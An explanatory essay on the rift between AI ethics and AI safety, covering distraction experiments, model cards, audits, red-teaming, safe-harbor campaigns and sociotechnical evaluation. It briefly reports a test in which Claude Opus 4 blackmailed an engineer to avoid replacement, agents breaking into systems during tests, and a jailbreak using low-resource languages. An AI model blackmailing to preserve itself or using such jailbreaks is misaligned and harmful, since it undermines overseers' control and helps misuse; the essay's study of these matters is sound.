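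The public record from 2023 shows little sign of neglect. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and interference in elections. Buolamwini herself called Biden's executive order quite comprehensive. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large awards that year to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and to Gebru's institute, and the ten-foundation pledge of more than $200 million followed on the first day of the Bletchley summit. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, however, so they may have decided on some of these awards before the warnings. The ten foundations may also have made their pledge partly because talk of extinction had alarmed them, in which case it helped bring in money rather than distracting funders.

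Google searches for Buolamwini, Gebru, Bender and other prominent ethics researchers were at least as frequent during and after the spring of 2023 as before. But ChatGPT had raised interest in AI generally, so it is more useful to compare weeks with similar interest in AI but different levels of interest in existential risk. In that comparison, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies) in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most other effects were too close to zero to detect. Searches for copyright often have nothing to do with AI, and the estimates would be wrong if some other event affected both searches about existential risk and the searches compared with them.

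Several ethics researchers, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time. This may only show that public fights attract attention. People can follow Bender for her remarks about doomsday without ever reading about the workers who label data.

In an early survey experiment with 82 students, those who first answered questions about AI safety were no less concerned about AI bias afterwards, and they supported policies against it slightly more. Students who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the other, though the correlation was weak (0.28). With so few students and several outcomes measured, the increase in support could easily be due to chance. People sympathetic to AI safety also produced most of this early evidence, so a larger test by someone else would be useful.

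### What happened when 10,800 people read the headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

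Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. A *P* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would appear to be supported by chance, so they also adjusted the *P* values upwards.

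| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
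| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the other seven effects are positive, whereas most should be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms. Only one of those six is statistically significant after adjustment, so the experiments don't show that talk of extinction raises concern about bias either. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

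The exception deserves more notice than the paper's title suggests. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, about 5% of the scale's range, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect is also plausible, because a biased hiring tool may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The third study did not reproduce it, but calculations from the published figures show that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a small effect of this kind remains possible.

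The design has other limits. Distraction often means that people don't think of a subject, but asking participants to rate the danger of bias makes them think of it. The participants also read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas people in 2023 lived through months of coverage. By February 2024, even the control group had lived through almost a year of warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure, not of the whole debate.

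Critics had more in mind than public concern. A minister can spend a month preparing for a summit on extinction while voters go on worrying about their jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanise AI, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible.

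Nobody seems to have tested the institutional claim properly. Officials' diaries, staff numbers, invitation lists and the questions asked at parliamentary hearings would be better evidence than a survey. Researchers could check whether an agency that took on existential risk opened fewer discrimination cases than a similar agency that did not. The Bletchley roundtables show that one government gave most of a meeting to catastrophic risks, but they don't show that it would otherwise have held a meeting about bias.

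### The quarrel was older than the letter

The distraction argument predates 2023. According to Hoes and Gilardi, the worry that misguided fears could misdirect resources goes back to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews from before ChatGPT, reports the same concern about stories of superintelligence. One expert praised the vivid stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books but said that a scenario was not the greatest risk just because it was easy to talk about.

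The hostility between the communities also predated 2023. Baum was writing about rival factions in 2018, and the dispute at Google had embittered many ethics researchers since 2020. In November 2022, Scott Aaronson said that the two communities despised each other, in a talk he published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He gave it a couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out and four months before the pause letter. Häggström recalls that Aaronson compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film, a joke that depends on outsiders being unable to tell the two groups apart.

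The events of 2023 therefore cannot have caused the split, but they could have made it worse. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an early version of their paper, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas wrote that the pause letter had "revealed" an identity-based conflict, which they called nascent. Both words seem apt, because the conflict existed before the letter but many people who worked on AI had not yet had to take a side. Afterwards, a researcher's signature or refusal to sign was public, and colleagues could read it as a declaration of loyalty, even if she had refused only because she disliked the wording.

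On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute and the youth campaign group Encode Justice published a joint letter supporting three American policies meant to address both present harms and future dangers. One letter is a small exception to a year of argument, but it shows that some alliances were still possible.

### Did researchers work together less afterwards?

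There is much less evidence about research than about public argument. Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% homophily figure pools papers from 2020 to 2025, so it can't show whether joint work collapsed, grew, or stayed the same after the pause letter. Annual figures from the same network would be far more useful. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years, including the main ethics conferences and the venues where most peer-reviewed safety research appears. Only 2.5% of these papers, or about 1,700, come from ethics conferences, which may be too few to detect a modest year-to-year change.

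A simple comparison of the years before and after 2023 could also mislead. Researchers often take a year or more to finish and publish a paper, so many that came out in late 2023 began before the quarrel. ChatGPT also drew many newcomers into both fields at about the same time, and newcomers start with few contacts outside the group that trained them. Their arrival could lower the share of joint papers even if the pause letter had no effect.

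A better test would follow people who had already published by 2022 and count their new co-authors from the other field each year. It could compare those who signed or publicly attacked the letters with similar colleagues who stayed out of the argument. If the fight hardened the split among researchers, the first group's count should have fallen more, beginning with papers published in 2024.

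## Which shared practices lasted?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety seldom write papers together, but many of them now use similar documentation and tests. Three practices have spread across both fields since 2018: publishing structured documentation for a dataset or model, having outsiders test AI systems, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. All three outlived the projects that began them. But people can share a practice without working together, since they can use a method for their own purposes without ever speaking to its inventors.

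### From datasheets to system cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones that list the voltages and temperatures an electronic component can stand. The dataset's creators would explain why they collected the data, whom it describes, whether those people consented, how workers cleaned and labeled it, and what it should not be used for. A company planning a face detector could then learn before training it that most of the faces in the dataset are light-skinned.

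Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues extended the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented in 2019 at the conference now called FAccT. A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limits. Most distinctively, developers report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, because a model can work well for women overall and older people overall but badly for older women.

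Companies quickly adopted model cards. Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, made them a standard part of its pages, and OpenAI wrote them for its early language models. In March 2023, OpenAI published a 60-page "system card" for GPT-4 and credited model cards as an inspiration. A system card describes a whole product, including its filters and usage rules. OpenAI took some of its headings from fairness research, such as harms of representation (demeaning or erasing a group) and of allocation (denying a group opportunities). It put them next to sections on weapons, cyberattacks and whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Gebru and Mitchell had both left Google by then, in the dispute over Gebru's paper, but companies they criticised were routinely using their format.

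The European Union's AI Act has since required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a standard form to fill in. The form covers the origin of the training data, the methods for detecting bias in it, and the computing power and energy used. Developers of the most capable models must also report on how they assess and limit severe risks. The code requires them to always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, are on a longer list of possible risks to consider.

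The intended readers changed too. Gebru and Mitchell wanted the public to be able to read these documents, whereas the European form is mainly for regulators and companies that build products on the model. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide who a disclosure is for and what decisions it should inform before they publish it. (Wallace works at the Partnership on AI, whose recommendations the article discusses and which is also a client of Allison-Hope's.) Their example is Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report of September 2026, which describes misuse that the company disrupted, including a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such a report helps governments and other developers recognise similar threats, but it would not help someone rejected by a hiring tool.

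### A smile detector and a frontier model

The contents of model cards have changed a lot. Mitchell and colleagues included a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 runs to about 120 pages.

| Subject | Smile detector, 2019 | Claude Opus 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group differences | Most of the results: four error rates, by age, by gender and by both together | A short passage: questions about stereotypes and a check for political bias |
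| Misuse | A few lines on unsuitable uses, such as judging emotions | Long sections on harmful requests, attempts to get round the model's rules, biological weapons and hacking |
| Loss of control | Nothing | Long sections on hidden goals, deception, resistance to shutdown and the ability to work autonomously |

The smile detector's card includes the false discovery rate, which is the share of people labelled as smiling who are not. If the detector labels 50 older men as smiling and 15 of them are not, the rate is 30%. Mitchell and colleagues found that this rate was much higher for older men than for any other group. Readers can therefore see from the card which people the model fails and what kind of error it makes.

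Anthropic's main test of social bias was a standard set of multiple-choice questions. In a typical one, two people of different ages leave a shop and the model has to say which of them is forgetful. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the older person is relying on a stereotype. The tests for misuse were more elaborate. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those who had the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it could not rule out this danger. To test for loss of control, testers put the model in a fictional company where it learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version, it tried to blackmail him in 84% of trials.

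Some of this contrast comes from differences between the systems. A smile detector can't take actions such as blackmail, so its card has no reason to discuss loss of control. A chatbot does thousands of different tasks, so it has no single error rate to break down by age and gender. But Anthropic used the ethics researchers' format mostly for the safety researchers' questions, when it could also have measured whether the model gives equally good medical or legal advice to people who write in different dialects. That would have been closer to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

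### Audits and tests of dangerous capabilities

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups. If a hiring tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6, well below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use such tools to have an independent auditor calculate these ratios and to publish the results, although the law sets no minimum ratio.

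Audits can lead companies to change their products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products of the three companies named in the "Gender Shades" audit of facial analysis a year earlier. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests that naming the three companies put pressure on them, although five companies are too few to be sure.

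Tests of dangerous capabilities became common later, mainly through AI safety. In 2022 and early 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found that it could not do so effectively. The center's testing team later became the nonprofit METR. Evaluators usually start with a threat, such as a novice planning a cyberattack, and divide it into tasks. They give the model tools and many attempts so they don't mistake a clumsy prompt for a lack of ability. Then they compare the result with a threshold at which the developer has promised extra protection.

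Audits and capability evaluations need different statistics. An auditor wants to know how often a system fails in ordinary use, which requires a representative sample. A capability evaluator wants to know whether a model can do something at all. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so a low success rate is not reassuring.

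Outside testers also came to depend more on the company. Buolamwini and Gebru could test commercial products without permission, but testing an unreleased model requires access from the developer, which can choose an evaluator it likes. At the time of Britain's 2023 summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute and about a dozen other groups objected that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Both fields now defend outside testing, but there is little evidence that safety evaluators learned it from bias auditors. Safety evaluators could also draw on software security and ordinary machine-learning benchmarks.

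### Red-teaming leaves the security industry

In military and computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own defences. AI developers broadened "red teaming" to cover attempts to provoke any unwanted behaviour from a model (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). A tester might try to get a chatbot to give bomb-making instructions or invent a criminal record for a real person. By 2022 companies were paying experts and crowdworkers to do this before they released a model.

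The practice became a public event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers included the convention's AI Village and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attack chatbots without knowing which company had made them. They chose from 21 challenges on topics including bias, false claims about people, and security. They submitted the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and judges awarded points. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models and produced more than 17,000 conversations.

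At the largest companies, outsiders currently have less freedom. OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network and chooses which ones to call on, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Developers also use other models to write attacks automatically, which allows many more attempts but tends to repeat known kinds of attack.

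In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 paper at the ethics conference AIES, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues doubted that red-teaming makes systems much safer. They looked at both real exercises and the research literature, and found little agreement about what red-teaming is for, who should take part, what they should report or what a company should do with the results. A company can therefore hold a small exercise, publish no details and still advertise that it has red-teamed its model. They compared relying on red-teaming as a cure-all to "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without protecting them.

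A calculation supports part of this criticism. If 1,000 attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a product that receives 100 million similar requests would fail about 300,000 times. The limit applies only if the testers' attempts resemble what users will do.

The best defence of red-teaming is that it finds flaws. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests. A safety researcher can read this result as a way for criminals to get dangerous help, while an ethics researcher can read it as evidence that OpenAI had protected English speakers better than others. But red-teaming is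 poor at showing that no flaws remain, so it becomes theatre when a company treats a lack of findings as proof of safety.

### The campaign to protect outside testers

The usage rules of leading AI companies prohibited much of this work when researchers did it without an invitation, and some lost their accounts without warning or appeal. Longpre and colleagues, who included Yong, argued that these risks discouraged even researchers whom no company had punished. Some studied milder problems to stay safe, or told only a few friends what they had found. Companies ran access programmes for approved researchers, but applicants without contacts inside the company might never get a reply.

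The paper proposed a safe harbor with two parts. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under the technical part, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. To the objection that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues answered that the promise would cover only people who follow the disclosure rules, and that a court could check afterwards whether they had. They added that companies could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance. Advance vetting matters more for the technical promise, because someone with an unrestricted account may obtain instructions for a weapon before a court can decide whether they acted in good faith.

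In March 2024 the researchers published an open letter making the same demands, and more than 350 people signed it. The letter avoided the previous year's dispute because nobody had to say which harms were worst. The accompanying paper listed bias, hate speech, privacy leaks and nonconsensual sexual images alongside weapons of mass destruction, and the same protection would help people who study any of them. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) supported the letter and connected it with earlier work by Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League on "bug bounties" (rewards for reporting flaws) for algorithmic harms.

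Companies made some concessions. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a post by several of the paper's authors. After the paper came out, Anthropic began paying for reports of new "universal" jailbreaks, methods that get round a model's rules on many subjects. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the exceptions to a poor general record, but does not show that the letter caused it. Anthropic's programme was for jailbreaks that could expose weaknesses in critical areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so it offered little to someone who had found that a model gave worse advice to Black users. None of the seven companies that Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reviewed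 offered full protection.

In early 2025 Longpre and a larger group turned to how flaws in AI systems are reported. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes their three proposals: a standard report form, legal protection for testers, and a coordination centre that would pass reports to every affected developer, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. The group's paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, has 34 authors, including Chowdhury, from the ethics side, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Oxford institute that produced much early work on existential risk.

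The campaign then produced a working tool. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues' *FLARE-AI* (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem, so the team made six questions compulsory and showed the others only where they applied. The team also accepted reports of every kind of flaw, whether or not it had harmed anyone yet, so they did not have to choose between documented harms and anticipated risks.

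The tool does not yet fully work as a public service. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the demonstration version could deliver reports to only a few organisations. They estimate that without such a system, notifying a dozen organisations of one flaw could take a day or more.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has made safe harbor a standard commitment. Companies that adopt its 2026 framework promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if someone else does. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else until it gives them notice, because it wants to coordinate the timing.

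### Longer documents, less disclosure

These practices can be widely used without being informative. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which developers compare models, can overstate a model's ability if the model saw some of the questions during training. Suppose a model saw 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, with answers, during training. If it gets all 300 right and 60% of the other 700, it scores (300 + 420)/1,000 = 72%, although its ability on new questions is only 60%. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how far the test and the training data overlap, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 leading companies disclosed this adequately. Most companies published their evaluation results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the evaluations.

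A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Roytburg and Miller mention the criticism that safety researchers use benchmarks and red-teaming as stand-ins for moral judgements, a practice critics call "safetywashing". The researchers who popularised the term in 2024 came from the safety field and showed that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more capable. A company can then present general gains in capability as progress on safety. Benchmarks still help developers notice when a new version is worse than the last, and a flawed public test at least gives critics something to examine. But benchmarks are much weaker evidence of how a model will behave outside the test, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 showed.

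The index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, with one point for each item of information, such as the sources of a company's training data or the pay of the people who label it. Its team includes several of the researchers behind the safe harbor letter, and in 2025 they added an item on whether a company states its policy on legal action against good-faith testers. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

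Part of the fall in scores comes from changes to the index. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team replaced many items, made others stricter, and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. But disclosure also got worse in some respects. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can meet most of the demands.

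Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects. The questions about data closely match those in Gebru and colleagues' datasheets. Companies have thus kept reporting their own tests but neglected the documentation that would let outsiders ask where the data came from and who did the work. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly on information such as usage policies, but they may have been more open before they signed.

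### Borrowing or working together?

Most of these shared practices were borrowed. Safety teams at AI companies adopted a format from AI ethics and changed its contents. Both fields took red-teaming and bug bounties from computer security. Audits and capability tests developed largely in parallel, so it is hard to find even a clear case of borrowing between them.

The research literature fits this account. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh closely examined the 163 papers in their collection that engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own. About three-quarters of these papers from each field discuss what evidence a claim about safety needs. Safety-oriented evaluation and benchmarking appear in 67% of the papers that place the two fields' concerns side by side, compared with 49% of those that engage with the other field and combine the two. Public oversight, including auditing and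 incident reporting, comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety but in only one of the 21 from AI ethics, even though AI ethics made algorithmic audits well known. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people can share an interest in testing without taking up each other's work on it.

Borrowing can also cause problems that joint work might catch. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, for instance if a filter treats a group's ordinary way of speaking as offensive. A safety team that adds the filter and an ethics team that checks for bias could each do its job properly without noticing that the filter is causing the bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would like researchers from both fields to jointly study such conflicts between safeguards.

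The work on flaw reporting is the clearest exception. People from both fields helped write its proposals, and the same core group has produced a letter, several papers and a tool over more than two years. That counts as lasting collaboration, but many of its leaders are specialists in evaluation, law or security at Stanford, Princeton and MIT who do not obviously belong to either field. They gave the two fields a shared practical complaint, that companies could punish people for testing their products.

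Tools spread more easily than joint research because a person can adopt a tool alone. A developer can fill in a model card without agreeing with Mitchell about justice, and can skip any sections they dislike. Before starting a joint study, two people have to agree on a question, find a funder and accept each other's standards of evidence. Companies also had reason to adopt these practices because customers, journalists and eventually regulators expected documents and tests from them. There was no comparable demand for joint papers.

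This also helps explain why flaw reporting led to real cooperation when model cards did not. Two companies can write completely different system cards and both will be usable, but a flaw reporting system works only if the people who send and receive reports agree on what counts as a flaw and what information to include. Its designers therefore had to bring both groups together and negotiate.

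## Did sociotechnical safety research narrow the divide after 2023?

In the summer of 2023, at the height of the argument over extinction, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, proposed that safety research should include much of what AI ethics had been studying. In a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called the field's technical agenda inadequate. They argued that current and future dangers could both be limited only by a sociotechnical approach, which considers an AI system together with the people, institutions and setting in which it is used.

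Researchers in companies and universities soon adopted the term "sociotechnical," but it is harder to tell whether they also began collaborating across AI ethics and AI safety.

### An old idea from safety engineering

The sociotechnical approach is older than AI safety. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list from an American research institute, points out that safety engineers have long used it. Engineers once checked each part of a plant or an aircraft and assumed that the whole was safe if every part was. That assumption fails in complicated systems, where interactions between the parts and the people can cause an accident even when every part works as designed.

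One method from this tradition is System Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. Then they map who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could come about. For an algorithm that scores benefit claims, the loss might be that an eligible family goes without income. A caseworker can overrule the score, so an unsafe action would be to approve a cut without reading the file. A likely cause would be an office that allows her only four minutes per case, and a more accurate model would produce fewer wrong scores without changing that limit.

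The same steps work for a safety researcher's problem. If the loss is an AI agent attacking a real company during a test, the control is isolating the network, and the unsafe action is leaving the connection open, as happened in Anthropic's tests in 2026.

Shalaleh Rismani, who has adapted the method to machine learning, presented it at a Stanford workshop in November 2023. According to Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, the discussion exposed some limits. The method suits mistakes better than deliberate harm, and it is harder to apply to chatbots, which people can ask almost anything. It also assumes that the analysts already know which losses they care about. AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree about which losses those are, so the method can help them investigate a loss together only after they have agreed to include it.

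### Misinformation in three layers

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the most detailed version of the programme in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They proposed testing every risk at three layers: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society, the economy and the environment. They used misinformation as a worked example.

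| Layer | Question | Possible test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the model produce falsehoods? | Factual questions; checking answers against sources | Whether anyone would believe them |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the falsehoods and act on them? | Experiments; observing and interviewing users | Effects that appear only when millions of people use the model |
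| Systemic impact | Do people lose trust in genuine news? Do false claims fill public sources? | Surveys of the population; comparing places with more and less access to the model | Whether the model caused the change |

Testing only at the first layer can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose each answers 10 million questions. The first gets 2% wrong, but it writes awkwardly and users believe only 30% of its errors, so it misleads 60,000 people. The second gets 1% wrong, so it looks twice as safe on a factual benchmark, but it sounds authoritative and users believe 80% of its errors, so it misleads 80,000.

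Accuracy is also a poor guide because a genuine photograph with a false caption can deceive many people, while a video of a cat scuba diving is unlikely to fool anyone. Several studies cited by Weidinger and colleagues found that people fall for AI-generated misinformation more easily than for human-made misinformation. Labelling synthetic content, the obvious remedy, can backfire because people who see labels on some items may trust the unlabelled ones more.

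At the third layer, outcomes depend heavily on institutions. In May 2023 several news outlets reported a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon as real, which caused the American stock market to fall briefly. Better checking in newsrooms might have prevented this without any change to the image generator. Slower effects are difficult to measure, but one team compared activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow in places with different levels of access to an AI system, to see whether people were contributing less to a public source of knowledge.

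Weidinger and colleagues also collected every evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023, and found that few went beyond the first layer. Three-quarters tested text, four tested audio and none tested video. Even well-covered subjects had gaps. Of 83 evaluations on stereotyping and similar harms, 17% covered associations between occupations and two genders, and they found little or nothing on disability, age, religion or social class.

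### Does the framework serve both fields?

Weidinger and colleagues say that their approach covers the risks that concern both communities and could help to coordinate their work. This is convincing for misuse. Researchers can ask whether a model can describe how to make a pathogen, whether it helps a novice to make one, and whether suppliers would sell the novice the materials. Safety and ethics researchers could each recognise their own questions in that list.

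Loss of control fits the framework less well. The framework lists 21 specific kinds of harm, from unfair representation to security threats, and none describes a model that hides its aims or resists being shut down. One of the broader headings mentions AI systems that get around meaningful human control, but the entries under it are misuse of someone's likeness, manipulation, overreliance and unpaid use of people's work.

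Timing is also a problem. Researchers can measure a system's effects on society only after people have begun to use it, which may be too late if the risk is existential. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts, simulations and comparisons with similar technologies before release. These are sensible substitutes, but they revive the old disagreement about evidence, since many ethics researchers distrust forecasts of unprecedented events.

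Under the framework, the companies that develop models are mainly responsible for the first layer, those that build products with them for the second, and governments and other outsiders for the third. This division matches each group's expertise. But a developer could run the cheap automated tests, publish the results and leave the rest to organisations with less money and no access to records of how people use the product.

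All 13 of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so it was not a collaboration between institutions. But five of them had published a paper together that June at the ethics conference FAccT, on whom AI evaluations represent. In this case at least, researchers with a record in AI ethics were adopting the word "safety". This is nearly the reverse of the suspicion that safety researchers had merely adopted the word "sociotechnical". The framework has since spread beyond both fields. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label language data, sets out the same three layers.

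### Is AI safety already for everyone?

A different way to narrow the divide is to argue that AI safety has always been broader than its critics think. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) made this case in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a year before their study of the divide. They thought that equating safety with existential risk could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general.

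They tested the equation with a systematic review, which follows a fixed search procedure so that others can repeat it. They searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following the references of 11 influential works. After screening the titles and abstracts and then reading the full texts, they kept 383.

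Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that goes wrong because someone mislabelled its training pictures. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, and included research on explaining what models do. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, covered agents that rewrite their own code or refuse correction, along with the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe, and add that existential risk still deserves study.

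One objection is that the search terms favoured this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and researchers who make classifiers tolerate bad labels may not consider themselves safety researchers. The review partly addresses this by excluding papers that did not give a need for safe AI as part of their motivation. It is more likely to have missed safety research, because it left out online forums and almost all preprints, a limitation stated in the paper. Its results therefore describe the peer-reviewed literature, which may differ considerably from the work done in AI safety organisations.

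Even if the review's conclusion is right, it does little to bring safety research closer to AI ethics. None of the eight risk types is discrimination or injustice, and privacy appears only as part of other categories. The breadth the review found is mostly in engineering, so a researcher could accept all of it and still have no reason to read a FAccT paper. The pair's later study supports this, since it drew on the review's collection and found nearly all safety papers disengaged from AI ethics.

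*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues for a definition that includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy. On this view, people should judge each effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between them. If funders and governments followed this view, an audit of a hiring tool could compete for the same money as research on deceptive models.

Some ethics advocates would see such a settlement as a takeover. In a November 2023 speech, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and vulnerable communities. Many people applauded the speech, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that it still centered policymaking on "safe AI". Chen is policy director of Data & Society, which itself recommends a sociotechnical approach to safety. The concern is reasonable,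 because a system that monitors welfare claimants could work without accidents and still be wrong to use.

### A safety argument for including more people

The Stanford workshop, held two weeks after the Bletchley summit, was meant to bring researchers from the two fields together. Its most interesting contribution to bridging them was a theorem from AI safety that supports a conclusion from AI ethics.

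The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his co-author Simon Zhuang had studied an agent that cares about several independent things but can give a machine only some of them as goals. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimising for those goals will eventually make the agent's situation arbitrarily bad, because it takes resources away from everything else the agent cares about. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell replaced the single agent with a group of people who each care about something different. The mathematics stays the same, but the machine now neglects the people whose goals it wasn't given.

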